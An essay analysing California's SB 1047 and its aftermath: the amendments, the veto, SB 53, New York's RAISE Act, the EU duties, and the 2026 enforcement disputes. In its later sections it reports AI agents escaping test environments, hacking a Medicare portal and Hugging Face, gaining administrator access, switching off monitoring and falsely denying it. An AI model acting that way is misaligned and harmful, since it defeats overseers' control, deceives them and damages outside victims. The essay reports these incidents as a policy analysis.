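On 15 August an Assembly committee passed a heavily amended version of the bill. Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes and the complaints that prompted them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

The objection about jail was the easiest to resolve. Earlier versions of the bill required a company officer to certify the model's risks under penalty of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that perjury has to be wilful, but argued that executives would still be afraid to guess at risks nobody can measure. Y Combinator's claim that developers could be jailed for failing to foresee misuse was wrong, because that is not perjury. The amendment replaced the certificate with an ordinary statement of compliance, after which the bill created no criminal penalties of its own.

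Wiener also dropped the Frontier Model Division, the new office that critics expected to extend its own powers. The amended bill gave three of its jobs to an existing agency, which would update the compute thresholds, issue safety guidance and write binding rules for auditors. A nine-member board, including one member from the open-source community, had to approve whatever the agency produced. The amendments also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which no agency could lower. This minimum largely answered the objection about small companies that adapt open models.

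The bill had previously required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill defined this only by saying it did not mean certainty. The new standard, "reasonable care", is the one courts already use in negligence cases. Under it, a company that ran sensible tests and followed a good protocol would have a defence even if something terrible happened. It remained unclear which tests of a frontier model would count as sensible. Eight House Democrats from California wrote in their letter of 15 August that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" (quoted in Roll Call, 2024).

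The shutdown duty took two attempts to fix. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that Wiener exempted openly licensed models in June. But the version that Andreessen Horowitz read limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer" only for derivatives, not for the covered model itself. On 11 August, Wiener told Lofgren that the bill clearly did not require a developer to shut down a model it had released. The final text applied the "controlled by a developer" limit to the covered model as well, which made his statement plainly true.

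The critics' best argument about open models still applied after the amendments. A developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause a critical harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Calvin answered that the developer would be responsible only if its model had "materially enabled" the attacker, and not if the attacker could just as easily have done the damage without it. This standard is close to the idea of marginal risk, and would have protected most open releases. It would not have protected the first open model that could help design a pandemic virus, but a safety law should discourage that release.

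Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed the changes, especially the public reports, but still opposed the bill. They argued that exempting small companies was itself dangerous, because the few companies that had to comply would be the ones influencing the regulator. They wanted rules that small companies could follow too. Their worry about regulatory capture is reasonable, but it conflicts with the more common complaint that the bill did not spare small companies enough.

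Other opponents barely adjusted their arguments. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies told Newsom that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". Neither description fits a standard of reasonable care. They also objected to making cloud companies identify large customers, a requirement that was still in the bill.

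### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters about the bill on 21 August. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He wanted Congress to make the rules instead. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill.

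Critics of AI regulation had accused OpenAI of seeking rules for its own benefit since Altman proposed licensing in 2023. Its opposition to SB 1047, which Google and Meta also objected to, complicates that accusation but does not disprove it. A company that wants to burden its smaller competitors gains nothing from a law that exempts them, so OpenAI might oppose this bill and still welcome a federal licence. The episode does count against the claim that SB 1047 itself favoured the largest companies, since most of them tried to stop it.

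Anthropic had said in July that it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it. In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said that the new version was about halfway between the original and what it had asked for, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. The company liked the requirement to have a safety protocol and be honest about it, because nothing then stopped a developer from making misleading statements about its tests. It also thought the burden on companies like itself was manageable.

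Anthropic still complained that the attorney general could go to court before any harm had occurred, that auditors would have to judge vague phrases like "reasonable care", and that the whistleblower rules were open to abuse. Amodei, who signed the company's letter, also blamed the bill's supporters for much of the opposition, saying they had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until late in the process.

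Supporters also made predictions. Anthropic expected that AI could be seriously misused in cyberattacks and biology within as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio expected the bill to encourage safety research and help innovation in the long run (Bengio (2024)). Elon Musk also backed the bill (Hetzner (2024)), although his company xAI was building models of the size it covered.

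### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, and the Senate approved the changes the next day by 29 to 9. Other counts differ by a vote. Senate opposition grew from one vote to nine even though the bill had become milder, which suggests the campaign against it had some effect.

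Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Unlike most critics, who had complained that it would cover too many developers, Newsom (2024) objected that it was too narrow. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A law that met this objection would have to cover some of the small companies that Li and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to protect.

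His other main reason was that the bill ignored how people use a model. He wanted a law to consider whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and he thought SB 1047 applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Howard and Ng had also wanted to regulate uses. But the complaint about basic functions is exaggerated, since the safety duties concerned mass casualties and damage on the scale of $500 million. If customers used a covered model to write emails, that would not have added to the company's duties.

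Newsom agreed with the critics that the law should rest on better evidence and should not hold back innovation unnecessarily. He asked a group of experts including Li to help develop new guardrails. Li's company, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024), and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors.

But Newsom rejected the claim that regulating AI is more dangerous than AI itself. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". He added that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that AI risk was a matter for the federal government, according to the House Science Committee Democrats (2024).

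## What happened after the veto

Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody can observe how it would have affected start-ups, open models or safety. California and New York have since passed weaker laws, and the EU has begun to enforce its own rules. Weaker laws can support the critics' predictions more easily than they can refute them. If even mild duties had driven companies out of California, SB 1047 would probably have driven out more, but the critics may still be right about liability or licensing if mild duties do no visible harm. Supporters may also still be right if a weak law fails to prevent an accident, since a stronger one might have prevented it.

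### What the later laws kept

The experts whom Newsom had asked for advice published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom presented it as a law that would "both boost innovation and protect public safety" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

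Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company tests for catastrophic risk, secures its model weights and responds to incidents. With each new model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It also normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the risks from using its models internally. A developer that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold mostly has to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents.

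Analysts for the California State Assembly called an early draft "light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for the safety plans. The final law set none either, so a company could comply with a poor plan as long as it described the plan honestly and carried it out.

SB 53 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that it lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Late amendments also limited the bill's new whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a broken rule, but a dangerous model may not break any rule.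 One change made the law stricter. The early draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and the final text lowered the first figure to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53. The agreed version drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%. But it requires companies to describe their precautions in more detail than California does, and creates a state office, funded by developers, to oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its effects can't yet be compared with anyone's predictions.

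The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could start enforcing them a year later. Developers of models on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

| SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU duties for models with systemic risk |
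|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | Kept | Kept, in more detail | Regulators see the plan, the public sees less |
| No release at an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Dropped | Dropped | Developers must assess and reduce risks |
| Ability to shut the model down | Dropped | Dropped | No such duty, but the Commission can order a withdrawal |
| Yearly outside audit | Dropped | Dropped | No yearly audit |
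| Incident reports within 72 hours | 15 days, for fewer kinds of incident | 72 hours, for fewer kinds of incident | Without undue delay |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Kept for some safety staff | None | Under a separate EU law |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Dropped | Dropped | None |
| Penalty of up to 10% of the training compute's cost, or 30% for later violations | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

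If a model's training compute cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $100 million for a first violation that caused harm, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue $600 million.

California returned to auditing on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, a state agency will approve "independent verification organisations" with the expertise to judge AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to decide what these organisations must be able to do. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, who must be independent of the companies they assess. Both laws concern who may audit and do not bring back SB 1047's yearly audit of every large developer. They resemble Ball's plan for private certifiers under government oversight, but nobody will be able to tell how strict the approved auditors are for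 at least a year.

### The critics' predictions

No frontier developer seems to have moved its headquarters or researchers out of California and given safety law as a reason. OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state, but they were worried about the attorney general's scrutiny of the company's restructuring, and OpenAI denied having plans to leave. The lack of departures is weak evidence against the original prediction, because few companies would relocate thousands of people to avoid writing reports.

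Investment has not visibly suffered either. AI companies in the San Francisco Bay Area raised about $122 billion in 2025, according to Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding. Six weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, one of the few companies subject to all of its requirements, raised another $30 billion. New companies also kept appearing. Humans&, a San Francisco laboratory started by people from Anthropic, xAI and Google, raised $480 million in January 2026, a few months after it was founded.

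These numbers rule out a collapse but not a small loss. If safety law had cost the Bay Area 1% of its 2025 funding, the loss would have been about $1.2 billion, which nobody could detect in a year when AI investment worldwide grew by about three-quarters. SB 53 also exempts most start-ups completely, so it can't show what would happen to them under a law that covered them.

Compliance costs would be better evidence, but no large developer seems to have published any. The costs are probably low, because the legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company can put the required information in the system card it would have written anyway. New York will require developers to submit a second set of filings and pay a share of its new office's budget.

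The prediction about open models depended mainly on the developer being responsible for modified copies. SB 53 dropped that responsibility, so both sides should expect it not to stop releases, and it is not known to have stopped any. Google, for example, released the weights of its Gemma 4 models in April 2026, but these are much smaller than the company's best models, and Lofgren's argument was about the largest ones.

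Two other predictions are now largely irrelevant to the law. SB 53 contains no criminal penalties, so no developer can go to jail for breaking it. In practice, it also doesn't affect universities, since none trains models with 10^26 operations. CalCompute, which was supposed to help academics, is still at the planning stage.

Chinese developers were still months behind American ones in late 2026. SB 53 could hardly have widened or narrowed the gap, because complying with it takes so little research time.

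The EU is a better test of the critics' claims, because its duties cover more models and its fines are large enough to matter to companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting the duties. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. None of them left the European market. LeCun, who had predicted that SB 1047 would kill start-ups, left Meta and started his own AI company in Paris, where the EU's law applies. He may have had other reasons to choose Paris, but the law didn't deter him. Still, by December 2026 the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, and experience with the GDPR suggests that companies' behaviour in the years before regulators impose fines is a poor guide to what happens later.

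### The supporters' predictions

Supporters of SB 1047 made fewer checkable predictions. In August 2024, Anthropic warned that AI could be seriously misused in cyberattacks within one to three years, and this came true near the early end of that range. In November 2025, the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI carrying out most of the operation. No comparable biological attack is known. Anthropic also doubted that Congress would act in time, and Congress has still not passed a safety law for frontier models.

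But even if a forecast of danger is correct, a law might not reduce that danger. Supporters expected published plans and incident reports to reveal problems early and make companies more careful. California was first able to test this in the summer of 2026.

### What the law missed in 2026

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, the country's government did not hear about it until September. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July and lasted about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI that November, alleges that the company had for weeks missed or ignored signs that its agents were getting out of the test environment. OpenAI says it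 learned from Hugging Face, days after the attack, that it had lost control.

So the victim discovered the most serious known incident, and OpenAI's published safety plan did not prevent it. SB 53's reporting rule played no part, because state officials decided that the attack fell below the law's threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A developer has to report only four kinds of "critical safety incident":

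- somebody gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The Hugging Face attack killed or injured nobody, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth kind, which involves deception, might have applied. But it excludes tests designed to bring out such deception, and an agent that escapes from a badly secured test environment may not have deceived anybody. The Medicare breach would have been exempt for the same reasons. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped in either case, because the RAISE Act uses essentially the same four definitions.

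SB 1047 would probably have required a report. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The increase could come, for instance, from a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, or from the failure of important controls. It is much less clear whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Its duty to add safeguards did not cover training and testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. The duties that did apply at that stage, such as being able to shut the model down, would have helped only if somebody had noticed what the agents were doing.

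Pho reports that Wiener says Newsom made a mistake by choosing the narrower law over SB 1047. Wiener has a point about reporting, because a law meant to give officials early warning works badly if it requires a report only after people have died or a model has tried to deceive its maker.

The EU's duties also have a gap, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The attackers included an unreleased model. SB 53 does cover internal use, and OpenAI may have described the danger in one of its confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, but the public has no way of knowing. California's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries or to incident reports, and the state won't publish its first anonymised account of the incidents until January 2027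 at the earliest.

### Alleged violations and the state's lawsuit

The published frameworks gave outsiders something to hold OpenAI to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that the model was the first OpenAI had put in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The group thought this rating required extra safeguards in case the model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. A weakness of this kind of law is that a company that writes its own rules can also argue about what they mean.

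*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a second, simpler allegation. The Midas Project says OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessments by the day it releases a model. If the group is right, anyone could have checked this violation without access to the company. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have followed either complaint.

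Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The complaint invokes California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are both much older than SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Such an order could affect the company much more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

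The investigation also uncovered more than the reporting rule had. California Attorney General Bonta states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In mid-October, Fortune had counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that the company had made public, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of incidents. Bonta also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to important systems inside OpenAI. He accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and "a smattering of publicly available information", as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

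No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Other states had also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The lawsuit gives critics of regulation some support. If a nineteenth-century nuisance law is enough to take OpenAI to court, perhaps California didn't need an AI law at all. Andreessen made a similar argument about criminal law. But the lawsuit came four months after the attack, and Bonta had to fight for information he would have had within days under a better reporting rule. Old, vague laws also leave companies unsure what they have to do, because "public nuisance" is harder to plan for than a list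 of reportable incidents.

Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, failing to follow them would also violate SB 53. Another incident may test the fourth definition. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and ABC News reported that one of them falsely denied doing so. The behaviour did not arise in an evaluation designed to produce it, but the company could still argue that the behaviour did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

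*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments decide on stricter rules. California would trust companies to design their own precautions and then check their claims, but so far it has done little checking. The report recommends that California ensure officials learn enough about serious incidents and increase the number of people who can evaluate models. Such people are in demand. Ball, who advised on the report, has since joined OpenAI, one co-author now works for Anthropic, and another has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

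SB 53 may have prevented accidents. A company that had to write down how it would stop a model from evading oversight may have fixed a weakness while doing so, and there would be no record of the accident this prevented. Supporters would need evidence to credit the law with such cases, as critics would to blame it for start-ups that were never founded.

### The fight over preemption

While California and New York were writing these laws, opponents in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. If the ban had survived, California could not have enforced SB 53. Later that year, an attempt to add preemption, which lets federal law override state law, to the annual defence bill also failed.

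President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous laws. In January 2026, the department announced a task force to bring the challenges. An executive order can't override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling.

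The order relied on critics' predictions about SB 1047. It argued that fifty different sets of rules would be hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that excessive state regulation would hold the country back in its race with foreign adversaries. This is a weak argument against SB 53 because start-ups are almost entirely exempt, and the RAISE Act copies California's thresholds and most of its definitions, so a large developer can reuse nearly all of its paperwork. SB 53 also allows the state to accept incident reports made under a federal standard at least as strict.

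The prediction about start-ups is more plausible for the law the order named, a Colorado statute on discrimination by AI systems. That law was aimed at the many thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI in decisions such as hiring. Preemption would treat the two laws alike, although evidence that a broad law burdens small companies shows very little about whether a narrow one does.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. Congress had not passed one by late 2026, and SB 53 was still in force. A federal law with better incident reporting would address the complaint about fifty sets of rules and fix SB 53's main fault. Preempting the state laws without replacing them would remove the only American law in force that makes frontier developers publish a safety plan and follow it, just as New York's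 was about to take effect.

At least one company, OpenAI, has become less hostile to state rules. In 2024 it wanted Congress, rather than California, to regulate frontier models, and it later opposed SB 53 too, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that a month after the attack on Hugging Face, the company asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". It may have learned from the attack, or it may have wanted a say in rules that now looked inevitable. Either way, its request makes it harder to argue that SB 53 should be overridden because it burdens AI companies.
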